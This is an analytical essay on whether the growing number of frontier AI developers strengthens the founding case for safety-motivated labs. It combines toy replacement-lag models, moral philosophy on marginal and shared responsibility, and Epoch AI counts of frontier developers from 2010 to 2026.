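# How the growing number of frontier AI labs changes the case for a safety-motivated lab

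## What a replacement baseline is, and why the number of labs changes it

A frontier AI lab is a developer whose best model ranks among the most capable in the world at a given date. People who thought AI was dangerous started several of the best-known ones: DeepMind (London, 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. These are safety-motivated labs, meaning that their founders gave reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for building it. A lab's founding justification is the argument its founders give for its existence. For these labs, the argument is usually that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not they do, so it had better be somebody careful.

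This reasoning predates AI. Politicians use it to defend arms exports to oppressive regimes, saying that the victims are no worse off than they would be without the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and holds that it often fails to justify the sale.

The AI version depends on a claim about a world nobody can observe, in which this lab is absent and others have filled its place. That world is the replacement baseline, and there are two versions of it. The existence counterfactual is the comparison with a world in which the founders never started the lab. That world lacks the lab's papers, its products, the researchers it trained, and any rivals founded because of it. The exit counterfactual is the comparison with a world in which the lab stops today but its past is unchanged. Someone deciding whether to found a lab faces the first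 comparison, while a chief executive deciding whether to carry on faces the second.

A lab's harm and influence should both be measured against the same comparison world. Its attributable harm is the harm present in the actual world but not in the comparison world, mostly AI arriving sooner or less safely. Its attributable influence is the additional good it does through its own models and its effects on rivals and policy. It is easy to bias the result unintentionally by measuring the good against a world where the lab never existed and the harm against one where it quits tomorrow.

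### An illustrative model

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the usual formula for one agent's contribution as the value of the world minus the value of the world without that agent. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how this difference changes as the number of labs grows.

Suppose that N identical labs work independently towards some dangerous capability, and that each has the same constant rate λ of reaching it per year. Rates of independent events add, so the first arrival comes at rate λN and the expected wait for it is 1/(λN) years. Take one lab away and the expected wait becomes 1/(λ(N−1)). The difference between the two is the delay that one lab's absence buys:

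1/(λ(N−1)) − 1/(λN) = 1/(λN(N−1))

There is another way to reach the same figure, and it explains more. Removing a lab changes the arrival date only if that lab would have come first, which has probability 1/N. When it would have, the world waits for the next lab instead, and that wait is the replacement lag, 1/(λ(N−1)) years on average. The delay is the chance of being first times the replacement lag. With λ at 0.1 a year:

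| Labs (N) | Expected wait for the first arrival | Replacement lag | Chance that a given lab is first | Delay if one lab is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 50% | 5 years |
| 3 | 3.33 years | 5 years | 33% | 1.67 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 20% | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.11 years | 10% | 0.11 years |

As the field grows from two labs to ten, a lab's chance of being first falls by a factor of five, and the delay it would create by staying out falls by a factor of 45. The harm from joining shrinks roughly with the square of the number of labs, while influence shrinks only in proportion to the number, assuming for simplicity that a lab's influence comes from being first. A crowded field therefore makes the case for joining look better. Suppose the world gains as much from this lab coming first, instead of a typical rival, as it would from q extra years of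 preparation. Joining gives a 1/N chance of gaining q but loses 1/(λN(N−1)) years, so it is worthwhile when q exceeds 1/(λ(N−1)), which is the replacement lag. A founder with one rival must believe that her lab's extra care is worth more than ten years of delay, but with nine rivals the threshold falls to about thirteen months.

That is the strongest form of the founding justification, and it is a respectable argument. But q is comparative, and ten labs cannot all be more careful than their average. Each founder also judges her own q.

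The model also assumes four things that fail, one or another of them, in every period from 2010 to 2026.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Labs read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train on one another's outputs. If a leading lab's results speed up everyone behind it, its absence delays the capability by more than the formula gives. If instead all the labs depend on the same supply of chips, they tend to reach the capability at about the same time, and the true replacement lag is shorter than the formula's.

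The effect of removing a lab also depends on how equal the labs are. If the combined rate stays at 1.0 a year, as with ten equal labs, but one lab accounts for 0.3 of it, that lab's absence causes a delay of 0.43 years instead of 0.11. The estimate of about forty days for an average lab therefore badly understates the effect of removing the leader.

Rivals also react to a new lab. If the tenth lab's entry frightened the other nine into working 10% faster, the capability would arrive 0.19 years sooner because of that lab, compared with 0.11 years if they didn't react. Rivals could instead slow down if the new lab's good example made them more cautious.

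Founding a lab can also lead others to enter the field, which is called induced entry. Suppose there are three labs, one of which exists only because the safety-motivated lab does. Without the safety-motivated lab, there would be one lab and an expected wait of ten years instead of 3.33. Its founding therefore brought the capability forward by 6.67 years, four times the figure in the table for a single lab among three. Induced entry can make the effect of a lab stopping today very different from the effect of its never having been founded. If a lab started with one rival and now has nine, stopping today would delay the capability by 0.11 years, but the effect of its founding depends on why the other eight entered. If they would have entered anyway, the founding brought the capability forward by less than it seemed to at the time, whereas if they entered because of it, the effect was far larger.

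### The chemist and the vacancy

A philosophical example has shaped how people think about replacement, and it resembles the case of AI labs closely enough to mislead. It comes from Bernard Williams's critique of utilitarianism in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the post will certainly go to a contemporary with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

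Under utilitarianism, George should obviously take the job. Williams disagrees, though he does not dispute the colleague's forecast. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. That doctrine gives George's convictions no special weight. It treats him as a channel through which other people's projects determine his decision, which Williams regards as an attack on his integrity in the literal sense. Anyone who agrees with Williams will give little weight to replacement lags, however long they are. Some people who refuse to work at any frontier lab hold this position, and the number of competing labs cannot refute it.

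For those who do care about the forecast, the problem with saying "someone else will" is that a new lab normally adds a post, whereas George fills one that somebody will hold either way. In the model, George's choice replaces one worker with a slower one and leaves N unchanged, so his taking the job does no harm through speed and may even do some good. A founder raises N by one, so the same reasoning doesn't carry over. Founders would be in George's position if the money, chips and researchers they gathered would otherwise have gone to another lab that moved just as fast. That may sometimes be true, but it has to be shown.

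Williams also sets aside the possibility that George's choice might set a precedent. He grants that people tend to treat what someone has done as something one may do, but says the effect depends on publicity and on the agent's standing, and George is a private man whose peers have probably made up their minds. Founders of AI labs, by contrast, are very public, and their peers include the people deciding whether to start the next lab.

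Williams admitted that all such examples are limited because they take the situation as given and leave out how the agent got into it. He thought this might be a bigger problem for his other case, in which Jim, a traveller who has arrived by accident on a botanical expedition, must decide whether to shoot one prisoner so that a captain will spare nineteen. The head of a lab in its tenth year who reasons like George considers only the exit counterfactual and leaves out the lab's founding.

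### Where marginal reasoning runs out

In the model, when there are ten labs, the capability arrives 0.11 years (about forty days) earlier than it would if any one of them stopped. The ten labs' individual effects add up to 1.11 years, but if all ten stopped, the capability would never arrive.

The figures are correct, but each is for one lab leaving while the other nine continue, and the effect of leaving grows as more labs leave. Starting from ten labs, two departures delay the expected arrival by 0.25 years, five by one year and nine by nine years. The expected wait is then ten years, and if the last lab also leaves, the arrival never happens.

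The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" in his essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He observes that most people would not take the argument very seriously once they look at the cases where it comes up, but that anyone who judges decisions by their consequences will find it very hard to challenge. He breaks it into several arguments, some worse than others.

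One of them is merely a confusion about size. In Glover's example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), 100 bandits descend on a village where 100 tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one man's lunch. They have qualms before the second raid, but then notice that each lunch is 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, which adds up to a whole lunch, and the villagers go just as hungry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, gives Glover's conclusion as the Principle of Divisibility: where many small acts add up to a definite harm, each act counts as its fraction of that harm, not as zero.

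Forty days is therefore enough to matter. If everyone alive has forty fewer days to prepare, the loss is small for each person but large in total. The forty days are an average over a 90% chance of making no difference and a 10% chance of making a difference of about thirteen months, but that 10% chance still matters. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists ignoring small chances among his mistakes in moral mathematics. His example is a nuclear engineer, who may not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

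The bean example does not settle the case of the ten labs, however, because each bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers 100 more beans, no matter how many others turn up. A lab's effect depends on how many other labs there are, so dividing the total effect of the ten labs by ten gives a different answer from comparing the total with and without one lab.

Parfit gives an example of this harder kind of case, which is called overdetermined harm. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If an act can be wrong only through the difference it makes, neither gunman has done wrong, because the man would have died from the other's shot anyway. That conclusion is absurd. Tomlin (2022) describes overdetermined harm as a group of acts that appear to harm somebody collectively although no single act appears to. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that an act can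 be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself.

Parfit defines the set as the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have suffered the harm. This excludes bystanders. If X and Y kill someone, the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not needed to make that true. If each of ten labs would eventually reach the same capability, the smallest such group is all ten, including any that are small, slow or well-meaning.

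But another of Parfit's cases may offer safety-motivated labs a way out. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life by an act that, as a side effect, kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit holds that Y acts as he should and that X alone is the murderer. This differs from a plain joint killing because Y would never have killed the man if X had not poisoned him. Founders who believe that others have already settled the outcome, and who start a lab to rescue what they can, see themselves as Y. Whether they are right depends on whether their lab would stop if the others did, which can be checked, at least in principle. If it would have gone ahead regardless, it is the second gunman. And if its own entry is part of why the others are racing, it is partly in X's position.

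Parfit later retracted part of his account in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. There he says that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that neither individually acts wrongly in the objective sense, which considers only what actually followed. He says that blame attaches to individuals and depends on what each had reason to believe when he fired. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Frank Jackson's view that considering only the effects of single acts is not a mistake, and Ben Eggleston's defence of Parfit's earlier position.

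The 1988 draft is more useful for how it sorts cases. Outcomes can be pictured as a landscape, with better ones higher up. If everybody is currently doing the worse thing, they could be in one of three positions. They are on a slope if any one person could improve matters by changing course alone. They are in a flat valley if changing alone would make no difference, and then each may as well try, since it does no harm and the rest might follow. They are on a lower peak if changing alone would make matters worse but changing together would make them much better, and then each needs to know what the others will do.

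If only timing matters, any one of ten labs that leaves the field gives the world forty more days. Safety-motivated labs in effect claim that their own departure would make things worse. Suppose a careful lab's extra care is worth three years of preparation (q = 3). If that lab leaves a field of ten (N = 10), the world gains 0.11 years of delay but gives up a 10% chance of that benefit, worth 0.3 years on average, for a net loss of 0.19 years. Yet if all ten labs stopped, the danger would be gone. Such a lab and its critics disagree largely about whether its departure alone would help or harm the world, which depends on q and N and can't be settled by moral theory.

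If it is a lower peak, the remedy is for the parties to move together. One method Parfit discusses is the conditional promise, in which each party promises to act if all the others do, but he notes that unanimity is hard to get among many parties. Here the growing number of labs counts against the safety-motivated lab. Although it makes the lab's own marginal harm small, it also makes the agreement that would remove the danger harder to reach.

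Glover warns that asking "what if everyone did that?" isn't a reliable test, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be much worse if everyone founded an AI lab than if everyone founded a lab that would stop if the others did. According to Pomona College's notes, he also feared that people would use specious versions of the no-difference argument to excuse terrible behaviour, and he discussed keeping the doctrine among the few who could handle it. It is much too late to do that for AI, because the founding justifications are public and the founder of a tenth lab can reuse the reasons that the founder of the second gave.

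### Equal shares

If the marginal figures leave none of ten labs responsible for their joint effect, one could instead divide the total among them. The standard method is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It is the average of what a participant adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined one at a time. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Shapley values* lists its advantages: the shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, and the order in which people actually joined does not matter.

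Applying this to the model requires a finite total, so the total here is the chance that somebody reaches the capability within ten years, with λ at 0.1 as before. A lab on its own has a 63.2% chance. A second lab adds 23.3 percentage points. Each lab is equally likely to be first or second, so its share is the average of the two figures, 43.2 points. The marginal figure is only the second lab's 23.3 points.

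| Labs (N) | Chance that someone arrives within ten years | Fall if one lab leaves | Equal (Shapley) share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 23.3 points | 43.2 points |
| 3 | 95.0% | 8.6 points | 31.7 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 points | 19.9 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.008 points | 10.0 points |

With two labs, the methods differ by less than a factor of two, so the choice between them matters little. With ten, they differ by a factor of about 1,300. By the marginal count, a lab can go from being a major cause of the danger to a negligible one as more labs enter, without changing anything it does. By the other count, it is still responsible for a tenth of the danger when there are ten labs.

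Sempere thinks Shapley values are better than counterfactuals in general, and *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them the indisputably correct approach where people cooperate. Both come out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, where the worry is that several donors will each claim credit for saving the same life. For AI labs the worry is the opposite, that the labs' shares add up to too little. Marginal figures add up to more than the total when every participant is necessary, and to less when every participant is redundant. Here the ten labs' marginal figures add up to less than a tenth of a point out of 99.995.

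The equal share fails as a guide to action, though, as Parfit showed. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are already on their way, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other lives alone. Her share of the joint rescue would be twenty lives, so under a rule of equal shares she should join them, and ten people die unnecessarily. The rule also errs in the other direction. If only four people can come and all four are needed, each share is twenty-five lives, so a rescuer who could save fifty people elsewhere should apparently leave, and the hundred miners die. The Shapley value equals the equal share in both cases, by symmetry. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends the marginal view against the double-counting complaint on similar grounds: if two judges on a panel of three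 vote for a debater, she and both judges are each fully responsible for her win, and this isn't paradoxical.

So a lab deciding alone whether to stop should use the marginal figure, corrected for how its rivals would react. A lab that quit to shed its equal share of ten points would lower the danger by 0.008. Equal shares suit questions that the ten labs face jointly, or that others put to them jointly, such as how to split the cost of a common pause or what each should pay into a fund against accidents. Neither figure measures blame. Parfit remarks that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out, and his two murderers do not deserve half each. Equal shares depend on which labs are counted, while the marginal figure mostly does not. For example, whether a firm that trails the leaders by six months is one of the ten changes everybody else's share.

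## Counting frontier AI developers from 2010 to 2026

The number of frontier AI developers in the first half of 2025 depends on the definition. Twelve firms had trained a model above the size threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk". Five had trained one within a factor of ten of the largest, and at least four had a model within six months of the best. Under the equal-share method, one lab's share of the danger would be a twelfth if N is twelve and a quarter if N is four.

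Nearly all the data comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models. One firm may own many of the models listed, so the headline model counts are well above the number of developers.

### Four ways to count

The simplest way to count frontier developers is to include every developer that has trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, usually 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold, including GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. OpenAI had eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. The other fourteen belonged to nine firms: Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese lab Zhipu (now Z.ai) with two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the oil company Aramco with one each.

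The fixed compute threshold is a problem because the frontier keeps moving. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. By February 2025 xAI had released Grok-3, at 46 times the threshold, yet it counted the same as Aramco's model, at 1.1 times. The threshold also excludes labs that build capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, falls 3% short of it but scores about as well as GPT-5 on benchmarks.

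Many of the compute figures are also guesses. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

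A second rule counts developers whose largest training run is within a factor of ten of the largest anyone has done, so the cutoff rises with the frontier. Grok-3 raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, which left xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with Meta included because of a model still in training. This rule excludes developers that have fallen behind, but it makes the count depend on what one firm does. Just before Grok-3 appeared, the largest run with an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff was 5 × 10^24 and every firm that had crossed the fixed threshold qualified. Grok-3's release excluded most of those firms, although none of them had become worse at building AI.

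Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and about an eighth of that for OpenAI's GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored higher.

Capability can be compared directly by counting the developers whose models are within some number of months, or index points, of the best model. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is roughly six months of progress.

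A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and a specialized model may score low even if it is very good in its own field. Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do so more aggressively. Scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data.

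The conversion from points to months is rough too. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because top scores rise in jumps, so a rival may match a score the leaders reached only four months ago and still be far behind their newest release.

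The last rule counts developers that state general AI as their aim, whatever they have built so far. Of the four rules, only this one would have included DeepMind in 2010. It also bears on the replacement baseline in a way the others don't, since a firm with a weak model and a large ambition might still fill a gap left by a leading lab. But such statements are easy to make, firms revise them, and a company that builds a very capable model for purely commercial reasons may never make one.

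### The counts

The table applies the four rules at seven dates. The final column is a minimum because it counts only the three best-known safety-motivated labs. A proper count would require checking every firm's statements as they stood at each date.

| Date | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Within six months of the best model | General AI as a stated aim (minimum) |
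|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | Data missing | Data missing | 2: DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2018 | 0 | 1: DeepMind | Data missing | 2: DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2020 | 0 | At least 3: DeepMind, Google, OpenAI | Data missing | 2: DeepMind, OpenAI |
| End 2022 | 0 | Developers missing (16 models that year) | Data missing | 3: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| End 2023 | 3: OpenAI, Google, Inflection | At least 3: OpenAI, Google, Inflection | 1: OpenAI | 3: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
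| Early 2025 (to June) | 12: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Aramco | 5: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | At least 4: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | 3: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Late 2026 | At least 13: the twelve above and Alibaba | Data missing | 3 or 4 (June): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, perhaps Meta | 3: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |

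The early rows are based on very few models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. They took over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Nobody trained at a similar scale until 2020, when Google released the chatbot Meena and OpenAI released GPT-3. The paper gives two totals for models of that size in 2020, eleven in one place and two in another. The lower figure is probably right, since Kumar and Manning also count two.

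DeepMind and Google appear separately in the 2020 row because they ran separate research teams. A count by owner would give two developers instead of three, since Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. The 2024 dataset treats them as separate until April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

Kumar and Manning count 16 models released in 2022 whose training runs were within a factor of ten of the largest, but they don't count the firms behind them, so the table leaves that cell empty for the end of 2022. Epoch AI's capabilities index goes back to December 2021, but Epoch warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the table leaves that cell empty too.

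The rules for who counts as a rival gave the most clearly conflicting results at the end of 2023. By then, three firms had trained four models above 10^25 FLOP. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, ranked first on the index until February 2024, so every other lab was at least nine months behind. The threshold count therefore suggests that two firms could readily have replaced OpenAI in December 2023, while the index suggests that none could.

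The late-2026 count of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is a minimum, because developers of the leading models no longer publish their training compute. The count includes Alibaba because of Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI estimates used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though it marks the estimate as speculative. It also includes Inflection, which trained a qualifying model in 2023 but has since stopped competing to build frontier models.

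### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4's year in first place was exceptional. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

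Those are changes between models, so OpenAI displacing its own earlier model counts as one. Globaia, an outside site that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4, over a somewhat longer period. Because only some of the changes are one lab overtaking another, seven weeks underestimates how long a lab keeps its lead. The new leader's margin is also often very small, and The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

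A better measure of replacement is how long each developer took to match a score that another developer had already reached. By June 2026, Epoch AI had published enough scores and dates to calculate this for nine developers.

| Developer | Best score | Model and release date | Earlier model that had reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | None | None |
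| Anthropic | 161.0 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Google | 155.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | 154.6 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
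| Moonshot | 151.4 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| xAI | 148.9 | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |

The lags are minimums, since an even earlier model may have reached some of these scores. The lags for the four Chinese developers agree with Epoch AI's own finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

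The first and ninth developers are 12.4 points apart, or between ten and eleven months at the current rate of progress. No score is available for a tenth developer, but the gap between first and tenth is probably about a year. The order in the middle is unclear because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for OpenAI's best model overlaps with those for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai. Only Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI fall clearly below it.

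Small differences in score or date can therefore change which developers count as "within six months". Meta is inside the seven-point line by 0.3 points, much less than the uncertainty in its score, so the table of counts gives "3 or 4". Moonshot was inside the line on 20 April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6, 6.5 points behind the best model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left Moonshot 9.9 points behind.

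In the toy model, ten equal labs had a replacement lag of about thirteen months. Anthropic took seven weeks to match OpenAI's best score. By that measure, a safety-motivated lab would justify its place in the field if its extra care were worth only a few weeks of preparation. But Anthropic had OpenAI's work to learn from. It might have taken longer without OpenAI, and we can't tell from these scores how much longer. The scores also reflect when labs released their models, and some labs hold models back, so the order in which labs reached a capability may differ.

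### From a raw count to an effective number

A count of twelve or thirteen developers overstates the competition, partly because some of them no longer compete at the frontier. Inflection has two models on Epoch AI's list, but it stopped competing after Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff in March 2024. Amazon did something similar with the start-up Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning still named Inflection among the newcomers making the frontier more crowded.

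The survivors aren't independent of one another either. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it computing power. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and supplies it, and Microsoft has long done the same for OpenAI. Nvidia is on the list and sells chips to most of the other developers. A shortage of Nvidia's chips, or a decision by one of the big cloud companies, could slow several labs at once, so their combined progress is less secure than the number of labs suggests.

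Size is the other problem. Economists deal with unequal firms by computing an effective number of competitors from their shares of a market. If s is each lab's share, written as a fraction, then

effective number of labs = 1/Σs²

With ten equal labs, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number, which is one divided by that sum, is ten. With four labs holding 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 3.3. If the 30 percent lab and the 10 percent lab had the same owner, the shares would be 40, 40 and 20 percent and the effective number would fall to 2.8. A minority stake would give a number between 2.8 and 3.3.

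For the twelve developers of mid-2025, the formula gives 7.3 if each lab's share is its share of the 33 models, and 4.3 if it is the lab's share of the models' total estimated compute. Both figures are well below twelve, but neither is very reliable. The first gives Aramco's one model the same weight as Grok-3. The second lacks compute estimates for half of OpenAI's models and two-thirds of Google's, and it assigns 39% of the field to xAI, which did not have the best model.

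Kumar and Manning measure concentration differently, by the share of a year's total training compute that went into the largest model. If that share is half, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. This limit has not risen steadily. GPT-3 took 46% of the compute they could trace in 2020, which gives a limit of two. Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, took 15%, which raises the limit to six. Gemini Ultra took about 37% in 2023, which lowers it to two. The 2024 figure is 10%, which gives a limit of ten, although they regard their data for that year as incomplete.

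An effective number is useful as a description of the field, but a lab asking about its own effect needs only its own share. In the toy model, if all the labs together approach the capability at a combined rate Λ, the absence of a lab that accounts for a share s of that rate lengthens the expected wait from 1/Λ to 1/(Λ(1−s)), a delay of

s / (Λ(1−s))

For a given combined rate, the delay caused by a lab's absence depends on its share of that rate and not on N. With a combined rate of one a year and the four shares above, the absence of the biggest lab would cause a delay of eight months, and the absence of the smallest would cause a delay of forty days. The absence of one of ten equal labs would also cause a forty-day delay, because each has a tenth of the combined rate, as the smallest of the four does.

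New entrants reduce the harm attributable to a lab only to the extent that they reduce its share of the total effort. A dozen small developers two years behind the frontier barely reduce that share, so a leading lab that justifies itself by the number of developers is using the wrong measure. A small lab that makes the same argument may reach the right conclusion, but only because its own share is small.

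A count of developers is too low in that it misses firms that build on open-weight models. Almost half of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues catalogued in 2024 had downloadable weights, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed ones. A firm that has never trained a large model can start from one of these. It isn't counted under any of the three rules based on compute or capability until it builds something of its own, but it would still affect what happened if a leading lab disappeared.

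### Whether the top group has grown

The number of frontier developers grew once, during 2024. At the end of 2023 no lab was within six months of OpenAI. At the end of March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 144.6 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all within four points of it. DeepSeek may belong in that group too, since the smallest gap that Epoch AI has recorded between the American frontier and a Chinese model is four months. By June 2026 there were three or four frontier developers under the same six-month rule. xAI no longer qualified, and Meta just about did.

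Most of the growth since 2023 has been among developers behind the leaders. The number of developers above 10^25 FLOP rose from three to at least thirteen. Five of the nine developers in the June 2026 scores were more than six months but less than a year behind OpenAI, and four of those five were Chinese. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from an American developer. New labs continue to appear behind the leaders. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, listed a new open-weight model from Thinking Machines, an American lab founded the year before, with a score of 20. It also listed GPT-6.2 Astra, which put OpenAI in second place.

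The longer record is also consistent with a small top group, though less clearly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the notable models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The median since 2010 has been three a year. The count has grown by about 11% a year, more slowly than the total number of notable models, and Epoch AI calls the trend weak. Kumar and Manning's counts for 2020 to 2023 are higher, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 models, but fall after 2021. All these figures are counts of models, and a single firm may have released several.

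Forecasts have the same limitation. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median for the end of 2026 is 77. They project the world's stock of AI compute, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes to training models that developers release, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their estimate of 23 models for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but the end of 2024 is only a year beyond the data they fitted.

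Kumar and Manning published these figures in April 2025. A month later, Epoch AI published a separate forecast that can be compared with theirs at the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both expect about 24 to 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027. By the start of 2028, Epoch AI expects around 80, while Kumar and Manning expect 47, with 81 at the top of their range. Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030, and its alternative scenarios range from about 60 to more than 500.

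These figures are hard to convert into a number of developers. At the end of 2023, three firms had released four models above 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, twelve firms had released 33, so the number of models per firm had doubled in a year and a half. At the mid-2025 ratio, 165 models would mean about sixty developers, but the number would be much smaller if the ratio keeps rising, as it will when the big labs release several large models a year. Most of those developers would also be far from the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no increase through 2028. Epoch AI says the number of developers still needs to be forecast.

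## 2010 to 2017: DeepMind's early lead and the founding of OpenAI

When Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind, almost nobody else who could train a good neural network claimed to be building general AI. DeepMind remained nearly alone in stating that aim until OpenAI launched in December 2015, but other labs could have done much of the same work.

Some of the best evidence comes from an email that OpenAI (2024) published while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk, then one of its main donors, comparing the labs' hardware. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. By his account, DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, while OpenAI had 600 in total.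 Sutskever was asking for money to buy more chips, so he had a reason to make the gap look large. He left out Baidu, the Chinese search company, which also had a strong deep-learning team.

If Sutskever was roughly right, DeepMind was not the best-equipped lab in its own company. Google had about 85% of the GPUs he listed for Google Brain, Facebook and OpenAI, which makes the effective number of competitors about 1.35 when counted by owner. Google, though not DeepMind, was therefore close to having no competition in GPUs.

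For most of the period, though, hardware did not hold labs back. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build general AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that top people, who produce the ideas, mattered more than big clusters of chips. He explained in June 2017 that a large cluster used to let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could compete with Google. On that view, any group with a few excellent researchers might have replaced DeepMind in 2014. Then it became possible to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and Sutskever thought the smallest cluster a competitor needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. The number of plausible replacements for a leading lab therefore probably fell around 2017, as universities dropped out, before companies with more money began to increase it again.

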